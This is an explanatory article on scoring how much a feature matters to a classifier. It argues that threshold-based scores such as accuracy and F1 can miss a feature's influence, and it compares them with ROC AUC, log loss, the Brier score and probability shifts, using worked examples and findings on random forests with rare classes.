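# Measuring how much a feature matters to a classifier: changes in AUC and predicted probability compared with accuracy and F1

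## Features, predictions and ways of measuring importance

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or scans into diseased or healthy. It works from features, the inputs that describe each case, such as the columns of a table, the words of a text or the regions of an image. Feature importance scores measure how much a classifier depends on each feature. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) write that such scores can show which inputs need precise measurement, make an opaque model easier to inspect, and point to situations where it may fail. As a test case, they estimated how much COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether people will reoffend, could depend on race and sex.

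Many of these scores are calculated by removing a feature's information and measuring what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that work this way. Three choices define each method: how to remove the feature, which behaviour of the model to record, and how to condense the results into a score. There are several behaviours to choose from, because a classifier computes a series of numbers before it assigns a label, and one can measure the change at any step.

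### From log-odds to a label

A hypothetical model predicts whether a hospital patient will return within a month. For one patient, it starts from a baseline of −1.2 and adds 1.5 for an earlier admission and 0.5 for age, for a total of 0.8. This total is the log-odds, or logit, defined as log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of a return. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model can keep adding evidence, and zero means even chances. Solving for p gives the predicted probability, 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69.

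Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a predicted probability into a label. A patient whose predicted probability of returning is between 0.5 and 0.7 goes on the list of likely returns if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. *Metrics and scoring*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, distinguishes predicting the probability of rain from deciding whether to take an umbrella. Some scores are based on the predicted probability, and others only on the decision.

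### Five scores for a classifier

Four cases from the same guide are enough to compute all five of the scores that matter here.

| Case | True class | Predicted probability of class 1 | Label at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of cases. Only C has the wrong label, so accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75.

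F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of cases labelled positive that are positive (here 1 of 1), and recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier finds (1 of 2). F1 equals 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the four cases, that is 2/(2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67. The formula does not include correctly labelled negatives.

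ROC AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one slides the threshold from high to low and plots the share of positives above it against the share of negatives above it. There is a simpler way to read the area, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists: it is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. So one can compute it by comparing pairs. Each pair earns 1 if the positive case has the higher score, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and ROC AUC is the average:

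ROC AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

In the table, D ranks above both A and B, and C ranks above A but below B, so 3 of the 4 pairs are in the right order and ROC AUC is 0.75. The accuracy is also 0.75, but this is a coincidence. If C had 0.45 instead of 0.35, ROC AUC would be 1 and accuracy would still be 0.75. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans form 2,958 pairs, which total 2,642 points, so the area is 0.893. The calculation uses only the order of the ratings.

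Log loss does use the size of the predicted probabilities. For a case with true class y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p, it is −(y·log p + (1−y)·log(1−p)), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. The log losses for the four cases are 0.11, 0.51, 1.05 and 0.22, an average of 0.47. Lower is better, and there is no upper limit. If C had received a probability of 0.01, its log loss would have been 4.6.

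The Brier score is the average of (y − p)², the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. Here the squares are 0.01, 0.16, 0.42 and 0.04, and the score is 0.16. Again lower is better, but no case can cost more than 1. (An older definition sums over both classes and gives values twice as large.)

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an overconfident forecast of 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.25. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is the same for both forecasts because they lead to the same label. Accuracy still rewards picking the more likely class, so it is a sensible score for someone who only needs to do that.

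*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) applies this test to 32 performance measures for models with two outcomes. It also checks whether each measures either purely statistical performance or the quality of decisions, with the consequences of errors properly weighed. F1 is the only measure that fails both tests. Accuracy, F1 and the other scores computed from labels are improper at any clinically relevant threshold other than 0.5 or the prevalence (the share of cases that are positive). The paper recommends reporting ROC AUC, together with a plot of calibration (how well predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies), a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the probabilities in each outcome group. This advice is about judging whole models, but it bears on features because many importance scores are the difference between two values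 of a performance score.

### Shuffle, mask or refit

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature means either replacing its values or building another model without it.

Shuffling works well for tabular data. The analyst randomly reassigns the values in one column across the cases, so that one patient gets another's age. The column keeps the same values overall, but they are no longer related to the outcome or to the other columns.

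Masking suits single texts and images. Covert and colleagues list methods that set a feature to zero, replace it with a default such as grey pixels, blur it, or average the model's output over many substitute values. With text, one can also delete the word. Some of these methods leave information behind, so a mountain is still recognisable after blurring. A model also treats zero as an ordinary value unless its developers zeroed out inputs during training, as some do, so that it would learn to treat zero as "missing".

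Refitting means training again without the feature. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter in a textbook on interpreting models, describes how to measure the full model's error on test data, delete the feature's column from the training and test data, train a new model, measure its error, and take the difference or ratio of the two errors. Statisticians usually call this "leave one covariate out", or LOCO. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, notes that refitting is computationally demanding when there are many features or training is slow. Shuffling needs only the one fitted model.

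*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that refitting compares two fitted models instead of holding one fixed, and that the second model can learn to make do with the remaining features. This difference matters more than the extra computation. The LOFO chapter gives an example from a model of daily bike rentals, in which temperature was one of the two most important features. When the author added an exact copy of the temperature column and retrained the model, the importance of both columns fell almost to zero, because dropping either one loses no information. This does not mean that the new model ignores temperature.

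Methods can also rank features differently in less extreme cases. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained one random forest on 731 days of bike rentals and scored its 12 features by shuffling and by refitting. Both methods placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data in the top six, but in a different order.

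Some methods mix these approaches. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes drawing new values that fit a case's other features, and shuffling a column before refitting so that the original and refitted models have the same number of inputs. These methods and plain refitting gave similar scores.

In *One Permutation Is All You Need*, Dorador (2025) attributes much of the confusion about feature importance to people using the term for different things: how much a feature matters in the population, how replaceable it is for a given type of model, or how much a particular fitted model relies on it. Refitting the model measures replaceability, while shuffling the feature's values with the model held fixed measures reliance. Dorador considers it correct to ignore correlations between features when measuring reliance, although others have criticised shuffling for doing so.

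### The permutation importance algorithm

Permutation importance is the standard way to score features by shuffling. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* sets it out as follows, for a fitted model and a table of data:

1. Choose a performance score and compute its value s on the intact data.
2. Shuffle the column of feature j and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and compute the score again.
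4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, starting from the intact table each time.
5. The importance of feature j is s minus the average of the K new scores.
6. Do the same for every other feature.

If accuracy is 0.90 on the intact data and 0.84, 0.86 and 0.85 after three shuffles, the importance is the average drop, 0.05. If the metric is a loss instead of a score, the importance is the average loss after shuffling minus the original loss. Fisher and colleagues prefer a ratio, the loss after shuffling divided by the original loss, so that 1 means no reliance and 2 means the loss doubles. Importance is best measured on data the model has not trained on, since a feature can look important on the training set merely because the model overfits to it.

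The algorithm does not specify which score to use in step 1. Accuracy was the usual choice in random forests, where the method was developed, but *Variable's Importance*, a textbook chapter that ranks the features of a model of survival on the Titanic, uses 1 − ROC AUC as its loss. The choice can change which features appear to matter. In a scikit-learn example, a regression model of diabetes, four features had an importance more than two standard deviations above zero over 30 shuffles when the score was R² or squared error. With percentage error, only three did, and the patient's sex was no longer among them. The library's documentation warns that the differences can be much larger for classifiers when one class is rare.

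Whichever score is used, the result describes only one fitted model. Fisher and colleagues stress that a feature that is vital to one good model may hardly matter to another that predicts equally well. A model can even depend on a feature that is useless for prediction. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that subtracts one feature from an exact copy of it, so that the two always cancel, and apply it to an outcome unrelated to either. Shuffling one of them breaks the cancellation and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

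### One prediction or many, output or performance

Permutation importance is global because it gives each feature one number for a whole dataset. A local explanation describes why the model made a single prediction, for instance that a particular patient will return. It is usually an attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature contributed. A feature can be decisive for a few patients and irrelevant to the rest, so neither kind of importance can replace the other.

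It also matters whether one records the model's output or its performance. If masking the age of the patient with log-odds of 0.8 removes its contribution of 0.5, the log-odds fall to 0.3 and the predicted probability falls from 0.69 to 0.57. Anyone with access to the model can observe that drop of 0.12 on the day of discharge, but judging whether the prediction has become worse requires knowing whether the patient comes back. If the patient does, log loss has risen from 0.37 to 0.55. If not, it has fallen from 1.17 to 0.85, which means the prediction was better without the age.

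Only measures of performance therefore need true labels. Both measures of performance and measures of output can be computed for a whole dataset or a single case. For example, Dorador shuffles a feature and averages the absolute change in predictions over a dataset, while the rise in loss can be computed for a single case. Dorador avoids measures of performance because shuffling a feature in a weak model sometimes improves its predictions, which produces negative importances that are hard to interpret.

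Whether a measure needs true labels is separate from whether it is label-based or probability-based, though the two are easy to confuse. Label-based measures use only the predicted labels from the model's output, while probability-based measures use changes in predicted probabilities or log-odds. For example, counting how many predicted labels change after a feature is removed is label-based but requires no true labels, whereas calculating the rise in log loss requires them even though it uses probabilities.

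### Two areas under a curve

"Area under the curve" has two meanings in this field. One is ROC AUC, which requires true labels and many cases, and is higher for a better classifier. The other is the area under a perturbation curve, which plots the model's output as features are removed one at a time in the order given by an attribution. This area can be calculated for a single prediction without a true label, and it measures the quality of the attribution, not the classifier. If the most important features are removed first, the output drops early when the attribution is good, so a smaller area is better.

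## Why accuracy and F1 can miss a feature's influence

Accuracy and F1 use only the predicted labels from a classifier's output, so a feature affects them only if removing it changes a label. For the hospital patient with log-odds of 0.8, removing age lowers the predicted probability of a return from 0.69 to 0.57, while removing the earlier admission lowers it to 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, only removing the earlier admission changes the label. A count of changed labels therefore gives 1 for the admission and 0 for age, even though age supplied a third as much evidence as the admission.

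The result also depends on the threshold, although the threshold does not affect the predicted probabilities. At 0.6, removing either feature changes the label. At 0.7, the patient is not on the list of likely returns even with both features, and removing either one leaves the label unchanged.

### The argument from the threshold

Here, a feature's influence means the change in the model's output, either its predicted probability or log-odds, when the feature is removed. The predicted label is 1 if that output is at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so removing the feature changes the label only if it moves the output across the threshold. With a probability threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 leaves the label unchanged, while a fall from 0.505 to 0.495 changes it from 1 to 0.

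*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013), a theoretical study of permutation importance, similarly shows that shuffling a feature affects the error rate, roughly, only if it changes the predicted class. The paper also defines a version of permutation importance based on the average squared change in log-odds. If the log-odds are a sum of one contribution per feature, this version equals twice the variance of the feature's own contribution, however confident the predictions are. The paper still considers this version less relevant than the error rate for classification. Anyone who cares only about decisions can likewise reject the definition of influence above, in which case accuracy doesn't miss any of the feature's influence.

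The problem grows with the number of features. Arnosti and Danyluk (2012) point out in *Feature Selection via Probabilistic Outputs* that each feature in a high-dimensional dataset tends to have a small influence, so removing any one of them is unlikely to affect classification performance much. Suppose a model starts from log-odds of zero and adds 0.5 for each of six features, for a total of 3.0 and a predicted probability of 0.95. Removing one feature lowers the log-odds to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92. Even removing any five of the six would leave the label unchanged. If each feature is scored by whether removing it alone changes the label, all six score zero for this case, although together they account for the whole prediction.

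The same problem arises in activation patching, where researchers replace the activity of one internal component of a language model with its activity on a different input and observe how the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that discrete measures such as accuracy can make significant components look unimportant because their effects are too small to cross a threshold. In one of its examples, the answer's rank jumps at about layer 15 but doesn't respond to the other changes in the answer's logit. The guide recommends continuous measures for exploration but accepts discrete ones for confirming a result, since accuracy may be what researchers ultimately care about.

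*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) applies this to a task in which a language model completes a sentence with one of two names. It mainly measures the percentage of the logit difference between the names that an intervention removes. The paper argues that a decrease of about 50% is still significant, even though the share of predictions that flip may be about 0%. For instance, halving a difference of 4 leaves 2, which lowers the probability of the favored name only from 0.98 to 0.88 (counting just the two names). These interventions act on internal components rather than input features, but the step from output to answer is the same.

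### Errors that cancel and scores that move in steps

Accuracy can stay the same even when removing a feature changes the predicted labels. The change in accuracy is the number of labels the removal corrects minus the number it makes wrong, divided by the number of cases. For example, if the removal corrects 50 labels and makes 50 others wrong, accuracy is unchanged.

Predictions can change while accuracy stays almost the same, and the best measurements of this come from compressed models. Compression changes the weights instead of the inputs, so these measurements don't show how much any particular feature matters. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied reward models, which score two answers to a prompt and prefer the one with the higher score. They compared each model's preferences before and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. In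 one model with a billion parameters, quantization changed 119 of 2,985 preferences. Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%.

That was the most extreme of 24 combinations of models and quantization methods. In all 24, more preferences got worse than better, so the changes never fully cancelled out, and sometimes they were far from doing so. Under one method, 265 of the smallest model's preferences got worse and 101 got better, and its accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Anyone watching accuracy would have noticed a problem, but not that 12.3% of the preferences had changed.

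In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right nearly balanced across several compression methods and question sets. This is surprising because a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and when a wrong answer changes on a four-option question, only one of the three other options is right. They traced the near-balance to the gap in probability between a model's top two options. For one model with 70 billion parameters, the average gap was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore changed more easily, and 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of them compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

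Suppose a two-class classifier's predicted probabilities are correct and its threshold is 0.5. If a case has probability p of being positive, changing its predicted label from positive to negative loses p correct labels on average and gains 1 − p, a net loss of 2p − 1. That is 0.8 of a correct label at p = 0.9 but only 0.02 at p = 0.51. So the predicted labels that are easiest to change, those near the threshold, are also the ones whose change lowers accuracy least.

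Counting every changed label avoids the cancellation. With more than two classes, a label can also change from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Dutta and colleagues leave these changes out of their main count, and including them would have raised it by 19% to 43%, depending on the question set.

Opposing changes can also cancel out in performance scores computed from probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that perplexity, a standard score for language models that rises with average log loss, can stay the same when a model gives some words a lower probability and others a higher one. An analyst who switches from accuracy to log loss avoids the threshold but still sees only the net change.

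Accuracy on n test cases can also change only in multiples of 1/n, so with 200 cases the smallest possible change is 0.005. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* points out that moving one prediction from 0.0001 below the threshold to 0.0001 above it produces a full step. ROC AUC has much finer steps because it compares pairs of positive and negative cases, and a test set with 100 of each contains 10,000 pairs. Log loss and the Brier score change continuously with the predicted probabilities.

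A simulated example in the same article shows how the coarseness of accuracy can mislead feature selection. The true log-odds of an event are 0.04 × (age − 50), plus 0.75 for men, so both age and sex matter. Harrell's talk *Information Allergy* (2010) reports the results for 400 people. A logistic regression on age and sex labels 60.0% of them correctly, while a regression on age alone labels 62.2% correctly, so including sex appears to make the model worse. But dropping sex lowers ROC AUC from 0.639 to 0.592, and a likelihood-ratio test of the sex effect, adjusted for age, gives P = 0.0005. The difference in accuracy is a net nine correct labels, which is due to chance in this sample, because knowing a person's sex could never lower expected accuracy if the true probabilities were known.

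### A worked example with two features

Arnosti and Danyluk give an example small enough to calculate exactly. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. In the table below, the best possible model predicts the true probability for each combination of values. The best model without a given feature predicts the average probability over the combinations that differ only in that feature. The labels, in brackets, use a threshold of 0.5.

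| x₁ | x₂ | Share of cases | Both features | Without x₁ | Without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10/22 | 0.495 (0) | 0.66 (1) | 0.45 (0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1/22 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.45 (0) |
| 1 | 0 | 10/22 | 0.825 (1) | 0.66 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| 1 | 1 | 1/22 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.75 (1) |

In a sample of 2,200 cases with these proportions, 495 + 825 = 1,320 are positive. The full model labels 505 + 100 + 825 + 100 = 1,530 cases correctly, an accuracy of 0.695. Removing x₁ switches the predicted labels of the 1,000 cases in the top row from negative to positive. This corrects 495 labels but makes 505 wrong, so there are 10 fewer correct labels and accuracy falls by 0.0045. Removing x₂ changes only the 100 labels in the bottom row, a tenth as many, but every change is a new error, so accuracy falls by 0.0455, ten times as much.

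F1 even improves when x₁ is removed. The full model has 825 true positives, 175 false positives and 495 false negatives, so F1 is 1,650/2,320 = 0.711. Without x₁ there are 1,320 true positives, 680 false positives and no false negatives, so F1 is 2,640/3,320 = 0.795. The 495 corrected cases all become true positives. The 505 newly misclassified cases add false positives, but F1 does not count the true negatives lost. The improvement also depends on the threshold. At 0.49, the full model would label the top row positive as well, and removing x₁ would leave F1 unchanged.

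The next table uses seven measures to show the effect of losing each feature. A positive number means that the score gets worse, except in the last two rows, where it means only that something changes.

| Measure | Without x₁ | Without x₂ | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.0045 | 0.0455 | x₂ |
| F1 | −0.084 | 0.029 | x₂ |
| ROC AUC | 0.142 | 0.099 | x₁ |
| Brier score | 0.025 | 0.038 | x₂ |
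| Log loss | 0.057 | 0.099 | x₂ |
| Mean absolute shift in probability | 0.150 | 0.109 | x₁ |
| Share of labels changed | 45.5% | 4.5% | x₁ |

Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss rank x₂ as more important, while the count of changed labels, ROC AUC and the mean shift favor x₁, so both groups mix measures that use labels with measures that use probabilities. The two features differ in how they spread their influence across cases. Losing x₁ moves the probability by 0.165 in 91% of cases and leaves all of those cases tied at 0.66, which lowers ROC AUC. Losing x₂ moves the probability by less than 0.1 in most cases, but it removes the certainty that a case with x₂ = 1 is negative. Those cases are only 9% of the total but account for about nine tenths of the rise in log loss.

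Accuracy differs from the other performance scores mainly in how little importance it gives x₁. x₂ is about 1.5 times as important as x₁ by the Brier score, 1.7 times by log loss, and ten times by accuracy. The accuracy loss for x₁ would also be very hard to detect in practice. On 1,000 random test cases, losing x₁ adds 4.5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 21, so accuracy would go up in roughly four test sets in ten.

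Suppose we change the example slightly, so that the probability in the top row is 0.505 instead of 0.495 and ten more of the 2,200 cases are positive. The full model now labels the top row positive. So does the model without x₁, which now predicts the average, 0.665. Removing x₁ therefore changes no labels, and accuracy and F1 stay the same. But the predicted probability still changes by 0.16 in 91% of cases, ROC AUC falls by 0.138, the Brier score worsens by 0.023 and log loss worsens by 0.054.

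The same change exaggerates the importance of the other feature, x₂, when it is measured by label changes or F1. Removing x₂ lowers the probability in the top row from 0.505 to 0.459. This shift of 0.046 crosses the threshold and changes all 1,000 labels in the row, although a shift of 0.16 in the same row changes none. Removing x₂ now changes half of all labels instead of 4.5%, and the resulting drop in F1 grows from 0.029 to 0.120. The drop in ROC AUC barely changes, from 0.099 to 0.101.

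### From single cases to a whole dataset

Nearly half the cases in this example share one probability right beside the threshold. In real datasets, probabilities are usually spread more smoothly, which makes accuracy better at detecting a feature's influence. If a feature shifts many predictions, some of them will be close enough to the threshold to change label, and the number that change will reflect the size of the shift.

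Suppose the predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and removing a feature moves each one by 0.05, half of them up and half down. Only cases within 0.05 of the threshold, a tenth of the total, can change label. Half of those move towards the threshold, so 5% of all labels change. In general, the share of labels that change is roughly the density of cases at the threshold multiplied by the average size of the shift.

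In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) derives a version of this rule for language models, where the decision is which word or word fragment comes next. The rule multiplies the density of cases in which the top two candidates are tied by the average change in the log-odds between them, then halves the product because only a shift towards the tie can change the decision. It worked well in tests on compressed models with five collections of text, where the typical ratio of observed to predicted changes was between 0.93 and 1.09 in each collection.

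The derivation assumes that the shifts are small compared with the spread of the gaps, equally likely to go either way, and unrelated to how close a case is to a tie. Removing a feature can violate all three assumptions. Deleting the word "excellent" from film reviews will lower the probability of a positive rating nearly every time, sometimes by a lot. If every probability falls by the same amount, the labels that change are those of cases above the threshold by less than that amount. Their share is close to what the simple rule gives only if the density of cases is about the same across that range. Large shifts also weaken the link between borderline cases and changed labels. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), which compares versions of one model converted to run on devices, found that small margins were a good guide to which decisions had changed only where the conversion had preserved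 accuracy.

For small shifts, the rule makes accuracy look better than the threshold argument suggests. In the evenly spread example, the cases that change label are on average 0.025 from the threshold. If the original probabilities were correct and the threshold is 0.5, each change reduces the expected number of correct labels by an average of 0.05, so accuracy falls by 5% × 0.05 = 0.0025. The Brier score worsens by the square of the shift, which is also 0.0025, so the two scores are equally sensitive in expectation.

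The Brier score measures the 0.0025 change more reliably than accuracy does. Only the 5% of cases whose predicted label changes affect the difference in accuracy, and most of those changes cancel out, whereas the Brier score uses every case. With 10,000 test cases, the expected loss of accuracy is about one standard error, which is hard to tell from chance, while the expected rise in the Brier score is about six standard errors.

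The assumption of an even spread also favours accuracy. When few predictions fall near the threshold, as often happens when one class is rare, the same shift changes fewer labels. With a fifth as many cases there, 1% of labels would change instead of 5%, even though the feature moves every probability just as far. Shewale and colleagues found a related pattern in their reward models. They counted a decision as vulnerable if the gap between its two scores was less than twice the typical disturbance from quantization. In every setting they tried, at least 89% of the changed decisions were vulnerable. Within one family of models under one quantization method, the vulnerable share of decisions fell from 24.9% in the smallest model to 7.0% in the largest, and the share that changed fell from 6.8% to 1.2%. Both shares fell partly because quantization disturbed the larger models less relative to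 the spread of their score gaps.

Label-based scores such as accuracy and F1 measure a feature's influence on a dataset, but they give more weight to borderline cases. At a threshold of 0.5, a feature that raises patients' predicted risk from 5% to 30% has no effect on these scores because the predicted labels stay the same, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% changes the labels. If the threshold is lowered to 0.2, only the first feature changes the labels, even though the model and data are the same.

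## The drop in ROC AUC as a measure of importance

When permutation importance uses ROC AUC as the performance score, a feature's importance is the drop in ROC AUC after shuffling its values. The analyst doesn't need to choose a threshold. Researchers introduced the best-studied version for random forests, to deal with rare classes.

### Replacing the error rate in a random forest

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the data, and the remaining cases, known as its out-of-bag cases, serve as its test set. The standard importance of feature j is the average rise in the trees' error rates (ER) after shuffling:

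importance by error rate = (1/T) · Σ (ER after shuffling j − ER before)

The sum runs over all T trees. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, put ROC AUC in place of the error rate and reversed the subtraction, because a higher ROC AUC is better:

importance by ROC AUC = (1/T\*) · Σ (ROC AUC before − ROC AUC after shuffling j)

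T\* is the number of trees whose out-of-bag cases include both classes, since ROC AUC is undefined without at least one positive and one negative. If a dataset has five positive cases and each tree leaves out a third of the data, about one tree in eight has no out-of-bag positives and drops out of the average.

A single tree can have a ROC AUC because it gives each case a predicted probability as well as a label. That probability is the share of positives among the training cases in the leaf, or final node, that the case reaches.

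### Why the error rate fails when one class is rare

A tree trained on very few positives labels almost every case negative. Janitza and colleagues point out that shuffling an informative feature will rarely make the tree label a negative case positive, because that takes a specific combination of feature values. Shuffling does break up this combination in the positives that the tree had labeled correctly, but there are few of them.

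Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are positive and a tree finds 10 of them. Shuffling a feature makes the tree miss 6 of those 10 and changes nothing else. The error rate among positives rises from 0.80 to 0.92, but the overall error rate rises by only 6/1,000 = 0.006. ROC AUC gives both classes equal weight. If the tree's predicted probabilities are all 0 or 1, ROC AUC is the average of the shares of positives and negatives that the tree labels correctly, so ROC AUC falls by 0.06.

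ROC AUC counts each positive 19 times as much as each negative, so chance changes among the 950 negatives are less likely to obscure the change among the positives. This weighting is the advantage, not the larger importance values, since increasing every feature's importance in proportion would leave the ranking the same.

### Experiments with rare classes

Janitza and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data with 15 relevant features and 50 noise features. The average values in the two classes differed by 1 standard deviation for five of the relevant features, 0.75 for another five and 0.5 for the remaining five. The rare class made up 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% or 1% of the data, and the datasets had 100, 500 or 1,000 cases. The researchers simulated 100 datasets for each combination of class share and dataset size, except 1% of 100 cases, which would have left only one case in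 the rare class. They scored each ranking by the chance that a random relevant feature had a higher importance than a random noise feature, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

The two versions performed about equally well on balanced classes. Both got worse as one class became rarer, but the error-rate version got worse faster. With 500 cases, of which five (1%) were in the rare class, its grades scattered around 0.5, while the ROC AUC version could still separate relevant features from noise. Because the total number of cases stayed fixed, part of the decline in both came from having fewer rare cases rather than from the imbalance itself. With 1,000 cases, neither version got much worse until the rare class fell below 10%. Strong features were easier to find. With only 100 cases, both versions identified nearly all of them as long as the rare class made up at least 20%.

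The researchers repeated the comparison on 2,613 sites in plant RNA, about half of them edited by the plant's cells. They added a shuffled copy of each of the 43 features as noise, then discarded edited sites at random to make the classes imbalanced. Both versions ranked every real feature above every noise feature when edited sites made up 50% or 40% of the data. At 30% the ROC AUC version was clearly better, and the difference was largest between 15% and 5%.

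These results are better evidence for weighting the classes equally than for using predicted probabilities. Janitza and colleagues grew their trees to the maximum depth, so most leaves should contain only one class. A tree's predicted probabilities would then nearly all be 0 or 1, and its ROC AUC would be close to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of correct labels in the two classes. Balanced accuracy uses only predicted labels, so a label-based measure might have done almost as well.

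Changing the score also doesn't change the trees, which still learn from unbalanced data and label few cases positive. This limits how far ROC AUC can fall. Janitza and colleagues nevertheless recommend their AUC version for ranking features by how well they separate the classes, and the error-rate version for people who want to know how much the error rate would rise.

Bradter, Altringham and colleagues, in *Variable ranking and selection with random forest for unbalanced data* (2022), compared eight versions of random forest importance. They used one, two or four of 121 real environmental features to simulate where a species was present. The resulting 1,080 datasets each had 100 to 300 absences and 5 to 60 presences. Some versions gave the classes different weights, discarded absences during training, or split the trees by a rule meant to resist class imbalance.

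Imbalance affected the ROC AUC version least. When only one feature mattered, and it had medium strength and little correlation with the others, this version consistently ranked it near the top except in the hardest setting, with 100 absences and 5 presences. Another of the eight versions used the same kind of forest with the error rate and failed in easier settings, so the choice of score alone made a difference. Discarding absences was one of the worst options and gave erratic rankings even with 300 absences and 30 presences. No version did well with weak features in most settings. All the simulated effects were additive on the log-odds scale, so the study doesn't show how the versions compare when features interact.

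Nam and Han (2023), in *Random Forest Variable Importance-based Selection Algorithm in Class Imbalance Problem*, found that the ROC AUC version's advantage was limited in a smaller simulation modelled on Janitza and colleagues' work, with 15 relevant and 15 noise features. With 50 cases and 20 negatives for each positive, which leaves two or three positives, the accuracy version put 8 of the 15 relevant features in the wrong strength group and the ROC AUC version put 6. Duplicating positives before training removed all the ROC AUC version's errors. Gini importance, which adds up how much a feature's splits reduce the mixing of classes, made one error without any adjustment. However, Gini importance tends to favour certain types of features, and this simulation could not reveal that bias because all its features were of the same type.

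With 100 cases at the same ratio, the accuracy version made one error and the ROC AUC version made none. With 250 or more cases, neither made any. These rankings pooled 100 simulated datasets, so they are much more stable than a ranking from one dataset would be. Still, both simulations suggest that ROC AUC helps most when there are enough positives to provide some information but too few to affect the error rate.

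Demaria (2025), in *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings*, also warns against importance based on the error rate. The paper instead measures importance by how near the root of each tree a feature first appears, and doesn't test ROC AUC.

### Shuffling on a large scale

*FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looks for features it can delete from its recommendation models, and shows why a single shuffle can be enough when there is a lot of data. Swapping a feature's values between two cases changes only those two cases' scores, so it affects only the pairs that include at least one of them. If both classes are a fixed share of the data, a swap can change ROC AUC by at most a constant multiple of 1/n, where n is the number of cases, so the variance between shuffles shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The argument requires a model that scores each case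 separately.

Ten times as much data should therefore reduce the standard deviation by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. For 381 groups of features in one of Pinterest's models, going from 15,000 to 150,000 examples reduced it by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2. Shuffling 150,000 examples once requires as many predictions as shuffling 15,000 examples ten times, but it gave a ranking closer to the ranking from 1.5 million examples.

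Even when the drop in ROC AUC from shuffling each feature is measured precisely, the drops don't add up to the effect of shuffling the features together. Arun and colleagues selected 189 groups of features that had looked unimportant for predicting one type of user behaviour, then measured their effect on predictions of another type, clickthroughs. The changes in ROC AUC from shuffling one group at a time added up to a fall of 10.7%, but shuffling all the groups together raised ROC AUC by 2.0%. Anyone who wants to delete a set of features therefore has to test the whole set.

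### What the order of the scores leaves out

ROC AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any transformation that preserves that order, as *LxCIM* (2025) notes. A model that gives every positive case 0.51 and every negative case 0.50 has a perfect ROC AUC of 1, and so does a model that gives them 0.98 and 0.02. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, log loss is 0.68 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

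Removing a feature can change a model's predicted probabilities without changing its ROC AUC. Suppose a model's log-odds are 2x + 2x′, where x′ is a second copy of the measurement x. Setting x′ to zero halves the log-odds of every case, so a predicted probability of 0.98 falls to 0.88 and one of 0.02 rises to 0.13. The order of the cases doesn't change, so the drop in ROC AUC is zero. Shuffling x′ would disturb the order and produce a drop, so whether a feature's effect is missed depends on the method of removal as well as on the score.

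ROC AUC also gives all pairs equal weight, wherever they are in the ranking. If 10 of 10,000 transactions are frauds, and 100 honest transactions rank above all the frauds and the rest below them, ROC AUC is already 0.99. A new feature that moves the frauds to the top can add only 0.01, but it reduces the number of transactions an investigator has to check to catch all ten from 110 to 10.

The precision-recall curve shows this improvement because it plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. In the example, precision at full recall rises from 9% to 100%. *Is the new model better?* (2020) compares changes in ROC AUC and in average precision, which summarises this curve. It finds that average precision gives more weight to high-risk cases, while ROC AUC averages over the whole range and can understate an improvement confined to those cases.

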